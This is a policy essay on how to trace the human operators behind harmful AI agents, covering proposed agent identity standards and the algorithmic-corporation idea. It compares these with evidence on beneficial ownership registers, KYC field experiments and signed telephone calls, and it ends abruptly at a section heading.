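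Part of the delay may reflect disagreement over what the protocol is for. At the group's meeting in November 2025, several experienced participants objected to the documents and asked for a clear statement of the problem first. One of them, Eric Rescorla, later co-wrote a rival design, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let websites admit the automated traffic they want, and limit how much of it they receive, without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) gave each design 40 minutes on the group's July agenda. The anonymous design might satisfy a website that only wants to keep its servers from being overwhelmed, but it would be of little use to a fraud victim.

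Work on delegation chains is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for an exploratory session on how to audit agents that act across several services, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an IETF draft from the same month, outlines records that would let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agents did. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, though according to the IETF, three of the five exploratory sessions at its Vienna meeting that month dealt with how agents communicate and coordinate.

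The AUDIT session took place at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives a participant's account of that meeting. In a joint session, two working groups discussed how existing protocols blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. This difference is crucial for tracing. If a credential identifies only the software, the camera shop learns which product the fraudster used, but thousands of honest customers use it too. Flanagan also points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Standards could therefore establish authority well without helping the victim learn the fraudster's name.

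A proposed worldwide registry shows that identifying an agent can be very different from establishing who is responsible for it. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier that no other agent can ever receive. At the two highest levels of assurance, each agent needs its own physical security device, such as a chip built into a computer, which can support only one identity. This addresses one difference between agents and companies, since each new identity at these levels would require another device. Operators could still register software-only agents, but with a label showing the lower level of assurance.

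However, Drake designed the registry for the agents themselves, and writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required". The central record covers the agent's identifier, its status, the registrar that sponsors it and the history of its devices. A shop could use it to confirm that it was dealing with the same agent as last month, but might not be able to identify anyone to sue. No administrator could revoke an identity, although other services could refuse to deal with the agent. The October version is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Drake's organisation, 1id.com, has built an implementation.

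W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the minutes of a World Wide Web Consortium community group, record a demonstration of MCP-I, Vouched's framework for agent identity, delegation and audit trails. The minutes also mention that the group had banned AI agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create a responsible party, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would be a legal person like any other company, except that AIs would run it for its human owners. The owners would give an AI manager a master key, and the manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to read emails but not spend money, and another to make purchases of up to $100.

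An act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate. If it does, the A-corp can't escape liability by arguing that a sub-agent exceeded its authority, because the sub-agent isn't legally a separate party. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, and could also show what particular agents may do. The camera shop's software could check an order against the registry almost instantly and reject one for $40,000 from an agent with a limit of $10,000. If something went wrong later, the A-corp would still exist even if the sub-agents didn't, and an investigator could follow the signature from the token to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owners.

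Some businesses would ask for these credentials without any legal duty, since an A-corp has assets and a reputation to lose. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough:

- People often can't choose the agent that harms them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to ask for its credentials.
- Dishonest agents may present false credentials, and the market can't do much about this without legal penalties and a way to detect them.
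- Some customers and businesses want anonymity themselves, such as money launderers and buyers of illegal goods.
- Other businesses would prefer not to know, because checks cost money and may drive customers away.

They therefore want the law eventually to require agents that take significant public actions to act through an A-corp, and to require businesses to check that they do. A business that didn't check might share liability for the harm. These arguments also apply to the other schemes, all of which need someone to ask for the credential. The lens fraud shows why the duty to check matters more than the duty to use an A-corp. If the agent had used no certificate, its order would have had no legal effect as an A-corp's act, but the shop would still have lost the lenses unless it had refused to ship. A duty to check does less against an agent that breaks into a computer network, because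 such an agent doesn't ask the victim's permission and has no reason to show a certificate.

Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps solve thin identity because the law would require "identifiable humans" to own them. Founders would have to disclose the owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. These rules would be a real improvement on those in the many US states that let people form companies without naming the owners. They would also prevent someone from secretly selling an A-corp and leaving the old owner's name in the registry.

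It would not prevent the student from registering an A-corp for someone else. The student would be an identifiable human and the legal owner, so there would be no transfer to record. The real operator would need only a copy of the master key. In an ordinary company, a hidden owner usually has to keep instructing the registered director, which may leave evidence. The hidden operator of an A-corp could instruct its AI manager directly and never contact the student again.

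Liability might make students more reluctant to lend their names, and a student who was sued might reveal who had paid them. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, so the owner would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could hold the student personally responsible if the A-corp had too little money or served as cover for fraud, but the student probably couldn't pay the $40,000.

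An honest business, such as a large retailer, would presumably want to own its purchasing agent's A-corp itself rather than have an employee own it. If the law required a human owner, the retailer would have to register an employee as a nominee, even though it had nothing to hide. If the law allowed companies to own A-corps, an investigator would have to find out who owned the company, and a fraudster could use a shell company as the owner.

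With an A-corp, victims would therefore still have to find out who owns a company, though they would reach that question much faster. In the lens fraud, a valid certificate would have led the shop from the order to a public registry entry within seconds. The entry would show whom the founders had named as the owner, and its usefulness to the shop would depend on whether anyone had checked that this person was really in control.

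## How accurate are ownership registers, and why do people file truthfully?

The British register of company owners opened in 2016. It lists "people with significant control", the British legal term for beneficial owners. Companies wrote their own entries, and for the first nine years Companies House published them without asking for identity documents or proof of control. The register's accuracy therefore depended on how careful and honest companies were.

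### Errors in the self-declared register

Anyone could download the whole register, so outsiders could look for errors. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness and a team of volunteer data scientists went through more than 10 million corporate records and compared them with other data, such as lists of politicians and disqualified directors. Most companies turned out to be simple. About 87% named at least one controller, and the average was 1.13 per company. But a large number of entries looked doubtful:

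- 335,010 companies stated that they had no controller.
- 10,150 named a foreign company from a country with no stock exchange that the rules recognise. Almost three-quarters of those foreign companies had links to places known for financial secrecy.
- More than 9,000 had a controller who controlled over 100 companies, which suggests a nominee.
- 328 belonged to rings of companies that appeared to control themselves.

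One controller, according to the date of birth on file, had not yet been born.

A company can truthfully state that it has no controller. If it has five equal shareholders, for example, each holds 20%, below the 25% threshold. But the statement was also an easy way to hide a controller, because nobody asked for evidence. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies said they had no controller, and a person with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 of them. In other cases the statement was probably a mistake. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, and his wife each held more than 25% of a property company whose first filing named no controller. His spokesman blamed the omission on an accountant. Someone reading the register could not have told whether a company had no controller, was hiding one or had made a mistake.

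Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5% of active companies. Global Witness pointed out that this figure mostly covered companies that had filed nothing, so a company with a false entry counted as compliant.

Global Witness repeated the analysis a year later in *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies* and found almost the same number of companies without a controller and a higher number in rings, 487. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, found that 20% of the 6.1 million entities on the register listed no individual owner. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities. For one company, 41 people each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, a total of at least 1,025%, which simple software could have rejected.

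Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025), from a British tax think tank, reports far more foreign companies named as controllers than Global Witness did. It counts foreign companies from any country unless they appear to be listed on a stock exchange, and its data include some dissolved British companies. The think tank matched the records by computer. It accepts that some of the 50,000 entries are lawful or harmless but believes the vast majority break the rules. Prosecutors rarely acted on such breaches, bringing 43 cases in 2016 and none in 2022.

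Even this unchecked register may have deterred some abuse. From June 2017 the rules also covered Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that had featured in several large money-laundering schemes. By the last quarter of that year, according to Global Witness, people were setting up 80% fewer of them than at the peak in late 2015. Bad publicity may explain part of the fall, and some people may have switched to another type of firm.

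### Identity checks since November 2025

Since 18 November 2025, directors and controllers of British companies have had to prove who they are. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), controllers verify their identity once, either through the government's online login service or through a firm that Companies House has authorised, and receive a personal code to enter for each role they hold. Companies House compares details from the identity check, such as the date of birth, with those on the register, and does not link the identity to the register entry if they differ.

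Directors must now verify their identities before a company can be formed, and new controllers have 14 days to verify theirs. Companies House phased in the requirement for existing directors over a year, as each company's annual confirmation statement fell due. This statement confirms that the company's details on the register are up to date.

*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that after one year, around 90% of live companies had complied and people had verified more than 12 million appointments, each of which is one person's role in one company. The process led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. Companies House expects the remaining companies either to have complied by the end of March 2027 or to be on the way to compliance or enforcement.

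These improvements have made it harder to form a company in an invented name or a stranger's. The personal code should also help Companies House see which roles belong to the same person. Global Witness found this difficult in 2018 because two people could share a name and month of birth, and one person could give several addresses.

The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions under the new rules on 16 September 2026, when a London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs (The Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). Two had signed company accounts without verifying their identities, though both had done so by the time of the hearing. The third had verified his own identity but had let a fellow director continue without verifying theirs. All three had also failed to file a confirmation statement on time, but none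 was accused of hiding an owner.

The one-year figures are also about identity. A verified appointment means the named person exists and has linked their identity to the role. The procedure for controllers doesn't require anyone to examine the share records, read a voting agreement or find out who instructs the company's bank. Tax Policy Associates gives the example of an oligarch who owns a British company through a Panamanian one, whose shares are in his chef's name. If the British company named the chef as its controller, the chef could verify his identity with a genuine passport and would count towards the 12 million.

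The 75,000 corrections probably show how often the register had the right person's details wrong, but they don't show how often it listed the wrong person. A company that claims to have no controller needs to verify only its directors. In the data Jofre and Knobel used, about 1.1 million entities had no ownership record, although many may have had a lawful reason.

To check control, Companies House could start by comparing each controller with the company's list of shareholders. Jofre and Knobel explain that this is difficult at present because Britain keeps shareholder information separately from ownership information and in a form that computers can't easily process. In 2019 Global Witness asked for identity checks and for evidence of control, such as shareholder information. Britain has since introduced the identity checks.

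### Foreign owners of British property

Researchers can measure errors more easily in a second British register because they can compare it with an independent list. Since 2022, most foreign companies and other overseas entities that own land in the UK have had to give Companies House the names of their beneficial owners. Parliament passed the law soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government promised the law would make anonymous foreign owners reveal their identities. A regulated professional in the UK has to verify the information.

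*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the Register of Overseas Entities with the Land Registry's list of properties in England and Wales owned by overseas entities. The lists shared no reference number, so the researchers matched them by company name, using software that allowed for small spelling differences. About 5,500 owners on the Land Registry's list had no match.

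Some of these owners had done nothing wrong, because they had bought before 1999 and were exempt, had already sold, or were on the register under a name the software didn't recognise. To estimate how often the software had failed, the researchers searched the register by hand for a random sample of 100 unmatched owners. They found 13 of them there, which implied about 700 missed matches overall. After allowing for all three explanations, they estimated that between 3,400 and 4,900 owners had unlawfully failed to register, or 12% to 17% of all overseas entities that owned property in England and Wales.

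Most of the missing information had other causes. Advani and colleagues also asked whether the public could find out who benefited from each of the 152,000 properties on the list. For 71% of them, essential information was missing or hidden from the public. These were the main gaps, and some properties are in more than one row:

| Gap | Properties affected |
|---|---|
| The owner appears to have broken the law by not registering | 9,000 to 13,000 |
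| The entity registered no beneficial owner | 11,000 |
| The entity was part of a trust | 69,000 |
| The entity named at least one company as its beneficial owner | 69,000 |

In a trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of other people. The public register showed the trustee, but any details of the trust went only to the authorities. (Members of the public can now apply to see those details, and since July 2026 they have not needed to know the trust's name, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026).) Mondaq's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* reports that in 87% of the cases where information was missing or hidden, the law did not require owners to publish it.

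The 71% figure therefore depends on what the register is for. The government argued that it was meant to reveal the foreign entity's owner, who may not be the person who benefits from the property, and that only the authorities needed to see the details of trusts. Advani and colleagues found that even by that standard, essential information was missing for about 38% of the entities that should have been on the register.

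The professionals' checks didn't prevent this. Advani and colleagues cite a review that concluded the checks were effective at confirming people's identities but not their "status", meaning whether they were the beneficial owners. Professionals did not have to verify an entity's statement that it had no reason to believe it had a beneficial owner.

*Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), by the think tank Tax Policy Associates, found that the real owner was hidden for 44% of almost 100,000 properties in January 2026. The fall from 71% does not show that the register has improved, because the two studies count differently. Tax Policy Associates counts an owner as disclosed if the entry names a British company, even one that claims to have no controller itself. It concludes that the overall level of non-compliance has not changed.

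When the think tank sorted the properties by date of purchase, it found that 9% of those bought before 2023 belonged to entities that had failed to register, compared with 1% of those bought in 2025. Over the same period, the share whose owners claimed to have no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%.

Tax Policy Associates suggests that weak enforcement has encouraged people to make false statements. That is plausible, but purchases by large investment funds could also have raised the figure, since many funds have no single controller. Firms also interpret the rules differently. Blackstone, a publicly listed investment company, registers its chief executive as the beneficial owner of more than 1,000 properties because he has significant influence over the company. Many similar firms name only the listed company.

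### What people gain by filing truthfully

Andres Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's work on beneficial ownership, offers an explanation that fits both changes. He argued in September 2026 that ownership registers work badly mainly because people gain nothing from being on them. By contrast, home buyers want the land register to show the right legal owner because the entry protects their property. Companies want the commercial register to show the right directors because other firms need to know who can sign contracts for them. He says this is why commercial registers worked well even when they accepted almost anything companies declared.

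A beneficial owner who stays off the ownership register can still vote, collect dividends and control the company, and the company keeps its limited liability. Companies therefore comply only if they want to or if they fear a penalty. There were no prosecutions in Britain in 2022, so companies there had little reason to fear one.

Foreign buyers of British property have a reason to register. Tax Policy Associates expects that the lawyer handling a purchase will remind the buyer to register and that the lender will insist on it, and the authorities can block an unregistered entity from selling. But an entity that registers and claims to have no beneficial owner can usually complete the purchase just as easily as one that names its owner. This would explain why almost all recent buyers register while more of them name no owner.

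Knobel's land example also shows the limits of incentives. He notes that when someone other than the legal owner really benefits from a house, property law protects that person even if they don't appear on the register. The incentive makes people truthful about the legal owner, because their rights depend on that name, but gives them no reason to name anyone else.

Knobel discusses two remedies. The first is to let shareholders vote and receive dividends only if the company's beneficial owners are on the register. This would put pressure on people who hold shares in their own names, but a nominee could register as the owner, vote as instructed and pass on the dividends. The second, which Knobel prefers, goes further and makes owners liable for a company's debts in proportion to their stakes. If the company in the lens fraud couldn't pay the $40,000, someone who owned 30% of it would owe the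 shop $12,000. He wants this mainly because he thinks limited liability is unfair, and he accepts that the effects need more study.

An agent register could attract operators by offering benefits such as access to shops, payment services or websites that turn unregistered agents away. Honest operators would probably sign up quickly. But if a shop checked only that an entry existed, a false entry would be as useful to a fraudster as a true one. To have a reason to file truthfully, operators would also need to expect to lose their access if their entry turned out to be false.

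### Slovakia's register of public sector partners

Slovakia has built a register on this principle. Since 2017, companies that sell to the state, acquire its assets or receive public money have generally had to join the Register of Public Sector Partners if the contract is large enough. The register held 28,358 companies in June 2020, according to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public registers of beneficial ownership* (2020). A company can't register itself. A lawyer, notary, auditor, banker or tax adviser has to identify its beneficial owners, and the register publishes a document explaining how they did it. Slovakia also presumes that some people, such as family members, act together, so relatives can't avoid the ownership threshold just by splitting the shares between them.

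Anyone who doubts an entry can take the matter to court. If the court finds the challenge reasonable, the company has to prove that the entry is correct. A company that fails to do so can face several penalties:

- The court can fine it up to the full benefit it gained from public contracts. If the court can't determine that benefit, Taylor Wessing (2019) gives a range of €10,000 to €1 million.
- Its directors can face fines of €10,000 to €100,000 and a ban from running companies.
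- If the court removes the company from the register, it can't return for two years and can't do business with the state during that time.

The professional who verified the entry must guarantee payment of the directors' fines unless the professional can prove that they worked diligently. The British property register also uses outside professionals but does not require this guarantee. The Slovak professional must also document the evidence of ownership in public and be independent of the company. In February 2026 the Supreme Court of the Slovak Republic considered a case in which the authorities had fined a company, its directors and its verifier because of a personal link between the company's management and the verifier's management.

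Two cases suggest that the register can reveal control that other records obscure. Váhostav-SK, a large construction firm, was close to bankruptcy in 2015 and owed more than €100 million to hundreds of smaller businesses. The campaign group Transparency International Slovakia and a data company traced its ownership through shell companies in New Zealand and Cyprus to five people in Costa Rica. In 2017 the firm was fined for misrepresenting its ownership, and that year it named the businessman Juraj Široký as its beneficial owner. The firm maintains that he acquired it only after 2015. According to Open Ownership, the firm's ownership structure was still complicated in 2020, but the filing made clear how Široký controlled it.

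The other case concerns Agrofert, the business group of Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister. In 2017 he transferred his shares to two trusts after the Czech Republic restricted politicians' ownership of news media. The Czech ownership register was closed to the public, but Agrofert also had companies in Slovakia. In 2018 Transparency International found that the Slovak register still listed Babiš as one of those companies' five beneficial owners. Agrofert replied that Transparency International had misread the Slovak legal term and that Babiš did not control the companies. U4 reports that the European Commission later confirmed a conflict of interest and suspended payments to his subsidiaries.

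The evidence only partly supports Knobel's argument. Open Ownership, which promotes such registers, chose these cases as examples of success, and they don't show how many other entries are wrong. The Open Government Partnership reports complaints from Transparency International Slovakia about inconsistent data and poor links between government registers. Slovakia also introduced the incentive of public contracts at the same time as outside verification, court challenges and heavy fines, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

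The Slovak register also covers only companies that want something from the state. A company set up to cheat camera shops would have no reason to join. A company can also stay below the threshold, because separate contracts aren't always added together. In an example from Podnikajte.sk's *Registration in the Register of Public Sector Partners*, a €90,000 contract and a €50,000 contract create no duty to register, but adding €10,000 to the first one does.

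### A register of agents that is 90% verified

An agent register with 90% of its entries verified could let investigators trace far fewer than 90% of harmful agents, despite what the British results may suggest. Suppose a register lists a million agents, and the operators of 900,000 of them have passed an identity check. Over a year, 1,000 agents cause serious harm. People who plan to do harm avoid the check where they can, so 600 of the harmful agents are unverified. Of the other 400, 100 are registered to straw principals. Investigators who rely on the register would reach the real operator in 300 of the 1,000 cases.

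The number of successful traces is the number of harmful agents times the share that are verified times the share of those whose entries name the real operator. Here that is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 300. The 90% doesn't appear in the calculation because it describes all agents, and nearly all of them are harmless. The table shows how the result changes if some assumptions change.

| Assumption | Harmful agents with a verified entry | Of these, entries naming a straw principal | Real operator found |
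|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful agents are verified as often as others | 900 | 225 | 675 |
| Another 50,000 honest operators verify, which raises the overall rate to 95% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Verification becomes compulsory, and the 600 unverified agents get straw principals | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

In the last row, every agent on the register is verified, but investigators find no more of the real operators than before.

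Verification could still help a shop decide which agents to deal with. In the original example, about 6 in every 1,000 unverified agents are harmful, compared with 0.4 in every 1,000 verified ones. A shop that refused unverified agents would avoid 60% of the harmful ones, but it would turn away 99,400 harmless agents. How long this worked would depend on how easily operators of harmful agents could find straw principals.

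Britain's Companies House reports how many companies have complied, but not how often the register names the right person when a company has been involved in a crime. An agent register's operator could measure this by investigating who was really in control in a sample of confirmed incidents. For overseas entities, Advani and colleagues similarly recommend that Companies House carry out both random and targeted checks, as the British tax authority does, because random checks would show how common errors are across the whole register.

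### Records that go out of date

An entry can be correct when someone files it and wrong soon afterwards. Overseas entities that own British property have to update their entries only once every 12 months. Advani and colleagues point out that a new owner could therefore stay off the register for almost a year, and that the entity could sell the property in the meantime. If owners are equally likely to change on any day of the year, the average delay before a new owner appears on the register is about six months.

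The same delay would be much more serious for agents, because an operator can hand over an agent by sending someone a password. Suppose a small software firm registers a purchasing agent in January and passes every check, including one that it controls the agent. In March it sells the account and the signing key, and in April the buyer uses them to defraud the camera shop. The register still names the software firm, which filed truthfully but no longer has any connection to the agent.

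Other details could change just as quickly. If the operator switches to another model vendor, an investigator who relies on the old entry will ask the wrong company for its logs. A thief who copies the signing key can act as the agent without changing the entry. Sub-agents may start and finish a task before anyone can register them.

Advani and colleagues recommend that overseas entities report new owners as they appear instead of waiting for the annual update. An agent register could require the same when an agent is sold, but it would rely on the seller or buyer to report the sale, and a fraudulent buyer would not want to. The register could also issue credentials that expire after a day or a week. Renewing one would show that somebody still had the key, but only a repeated identity check would show that it was the same person. Honest operators would find daily identity checks tiresome.

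The register would also have to keep old entries, with dates. If the shop discovers in June that it was defrauded in April, it needs to know who controlled the agent in April. Tax Policy Associates notes that Britain has no way to correct the ownership entry of a dissolved company, so a false name stays on the record. Many agents will have stopped running before their victims notice any harm, so the register would need a way to correct entries for agents that no longer exist.

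## Do gatekeepers find out who their customers are?

Companies wrote their own entries in the British ownership register, but a bank is supposed to form its own view of who is behind a company before it opens an account. It does this through a KYC check. The steps are similar almost everywhere, because most countries have written FATF's standards into their laws. Suppose the company in the lens fraud applies for a bank account so that it can pay its model vendor:

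1. The bank identifies the customer. It asks for the company's certificate of incorporation, its articles and its registered address.
2. The bank identifies the beneficial owner. It obtains a verified copy of that person's passport or meets them, and it should also establish that they really own or control the company.
3. The bank judges the risk. It considers where the company was formed and what business it does. For a riskier customer it should ask for more, such as evidence of where the owner's wealth came from, and it may refuse.
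4. The bank monitors the account. If the company called itself a consultancy but its income comes from people buying camera lenses, someone should ask why.
5. The bank reports suspicious activity to the authorities, generally without telling the customer.

If the police later trace a payment to this bank, they can ask for the file. Whether the file leads them beyond the company depends mostly on how well the bank did the second step.

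The bank pays for these checks, and honest customers have to find the documents and wait. Many of those who benefit, like the camera shop, are strangers to the bank. When a check is lax, the bank earns a fee and the employee who won the account may get a bonus, while the victim bears the loss. Governments try to correct this with penalties, which have reached billions of dollars for some large banks. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) quotes a senior banker who said the standard response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling". It also cites a 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator, which found that more than half of the banks had skipped the extra checks on high-risk customers, and that some explained this by saying the customer was "very nice".

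### Asking for an anonymous company

Firms rarely admit to breaking rules and most failures never become public, so surveys and scandals don't show how often gatekeepers fail. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested company formation agents by posing as customers, though they never bought a company. Around 2010 and 2011 they sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what the company would cost and which identity documents he would need.

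The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, as in a drug trial. In the placebo version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

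A reply counted as fully compliant if the agent asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of all replies, 48% offered a company without asking for this, including 22% that asked for no identity document at all. Most of the rest were split about evenly between refusals and fully compliant replies, so only about a quarter of all replies met the standard. One agent offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25. Another had said in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

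The researchers reported most results as a share of all emails sent. The table below shows the results for the international sample as a share of replies instead, counting refusals as replies.

| Version of the email | Emails that got a reply | Replies demanding certified ID | Replies demanding no ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| Mentions international rules | 51% | 33% | 17% |
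| Mentions penalties | 50% | 32% | 15% |
| Corruption risk | 46% | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorism risk | 42% | 37% | 13% |
| Offers extra money | 50% | 28% | 12% |

The recalculation weakens one of the best-known findings. In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) call it alarming that the risk of corruption reduced compliance. Compliance did fall as a share of emails sent, but largely because fewer agents replied. Agents who replied to the customer who posed a corruption risk asked for certified documents almost as often as those who replied to the Norwegian. The effect of offering extra money also looks weaker, since a fall from 34% to 28% could be chance in samples of this size. Comparing only replies can also mislead, because the agents who answer a suspicious customer may differ from those who answer an ordinary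 one. Either way, the agents failed to check riskier customers more thoroughly, which the rules require.

Most of the agents who stayed silent probably weren't turning away customers they distrusted. To test this, the researchers sent them a harmless message that asked only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too.

### Rich countries and tax havens

To compare countries, Findley and colleagues calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company with no identity check. If 5% of approaches succeed, the number is 20. The average was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. It was easier to get one from American formation agents, other than law firms, than from agents in any other country except Kenya. In a separate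 sample of 1,722 American firms, only ten replies asked for certified identification.

The contrast suggests that governments can make gatekeepers check if they want to. Many tax havens had come under foreign pressure to license formation agents and inspect their files, while the United States left its agents largely unregulated. Cost is a weak excuse for not checking, since agents in poor countries did better than those in rich ones.

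Stricter laws explain only part of the difference, however. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the experiment's results with an index of each country's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. Agents in countries with stricter laws tended to comply more. The researchers call the relationship relatively strong, but the index accounted for only 17% of the variation between countries. The most important exception was the United States, where agents complied far less than the country's laws would predict.

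The same paper reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new approaches, after governments had tightened their rules considerably. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, which might reflect more caution. The small deterioration may not be real, because the researchers used a new list of agents and some old firms had closed. But there was no sign of the improvement that the new rules were meant to bring.

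### Asking for a bank account

An anonymous company without a bank account is of limited use to a fraudster, and banks face much closer supervision than formation agents. For their next experiment, Findley and colleagues set out to form real companies in places with very different reputations, including Australia, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. The Pakistani company was still not fully formed after two years. They then emailed about 5,000 banks three times each to request an account and ask what documents it would require.

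The emails gave the company's turnover as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Some also mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others said the owner insisted on secrecy. This time the information was true, though the researchers didn't mention the experiment.

The banks mostly treated risky and safe companies alike, although 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted that they would react strongly to risk. The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 requests (22.7%). They refused companies more often if the companies demanded secrecy or had links to Pakistan, but they didn't ask those companies for proper identification more often. Banks therefore seem to decide whether they want a customer without adjusting the check. They asked companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for proper identification less often than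 they asked companies from Australia and New Zealand.

Turnover made no significant difference either, which is some evidence against the theory that banks knowingly accept more risk for more profit. The researchers think that large organisations follow scripts, so an employee works through the same checklist for every company. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), says only that the results may be consistent with this explanation.

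About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that these had to be the owner's. These banks would have accepted the passport of the researcher who wrote the email, who was only the company's representative. Establishing who controls a company takes judgment, so it is harder to put on a checklist than a passport copy.

The experiment recorded what banks told an enquirer by email, so it may make them look laxer than they are. A compliance department might ask for more after receiving a formal application, but it might also miss things that the bank got right in its first reply.

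### What KYC achieves and what it costs

These experiments measure whether gatekeepers follow the rules, not whether the rules reduce crime. Even the people in charge of the system have doubts about both. Findley and colleagues quote FATF's president, who in 2021 described a "widespread failure in effective supervision and compliance". Two years earlier, its executive secretary had said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and often became a box-ticking exercise.

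The costs are easier to estimate. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so may have an interest in the figure, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at about $206 billion a year in 2023. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, estimated in 2020 that the anti-money-laundering system reduced criminals' finances by less than 0.1% and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recovered from them.

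Pol's comparison is the most damaging evidence against the system, but it depends on treating recovered money as the measure of success. A fraudster who gives up because no bank will open an account leaves nothing to recover. Recoveries also leave out the fees launderers pay professionals to get them past the checks. Supporters of KYC can therefore always say that its main benefits are invisible. No country runs a modern banking system without KYC, so nobody has a good comparison, and estimates of how much criminal money exists are very rough. It seems fair to conclude that KYC recovers very little for what it costs, and that its effect on the amount of crime is unknown.

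To trace an AI agent, an investigator who asks a gatekeeper for a customer's file needs it to name the right person, whether or not the check has deterred anyone else. None of these studies measured how often files do this. The bank replies suggest that many would not, because a bank that accepts a representative's passport will have a complete file that names the wrong person.

### Signed telephone calls

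American telephone companies have tried something close to an agent credential, on a very large scale. Fraudsters often make a call appear to come from a number that isn't theirs. To prevent this, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms in the United States, requires carriers to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. As the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains, the carrier that puts the call on the network adds a signature, the caller's number and a grade. The carrier at the other end checks the signature with a public key. There are three grades:

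- An A means that the signing carrier knows its customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number.
- A B means that it knows the customer but cannot confirm the right to the number.
- A C means that it can say only where the call entered its network.

The signature identifies the carrier, not the caller. Even when a carrier gives a call an A, it only claims to know its direct customer, which may be another telephone company that resells the service. A person who answers a call with a valid signature and a genuine number may still not know who is calling.

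The software company TransNexus publishes monthly data from hundreds of carriers that use its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had seen. Robocalls, which are automated calls and sometimes lawful, made up 1.6% of the calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C, so the grades are somewhat informative. But A is by far the most common grade, and these figures imply that about 39% of signed robocalls were graded A. The ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

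Some of these grades may be false. The FCC's document quotes an industry complaint that carriers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity", so a carrier that questions its customers closely loses business to one that doesn't. Many other grades may be accurate, because a robocaller can be a paying customer with a real name and its own number, and its carrier can truthfully give its calls an A.

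Signatures do help investigators find the carriers that let illegal calls through. ZipDX, a telecoms company that analyses suspicious calls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data. Investigators can also trace a call by asking each carrier in turn where the call came from, and carriers have 24 hours to answer. In November 2026 the FCC ordered American networks to stop accepting traffic from eight carriers that had ignored several such requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Someone harmed by an AI agent has no comparable procedure for tracing a task from one company to the next.

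### False filings by telephone companies

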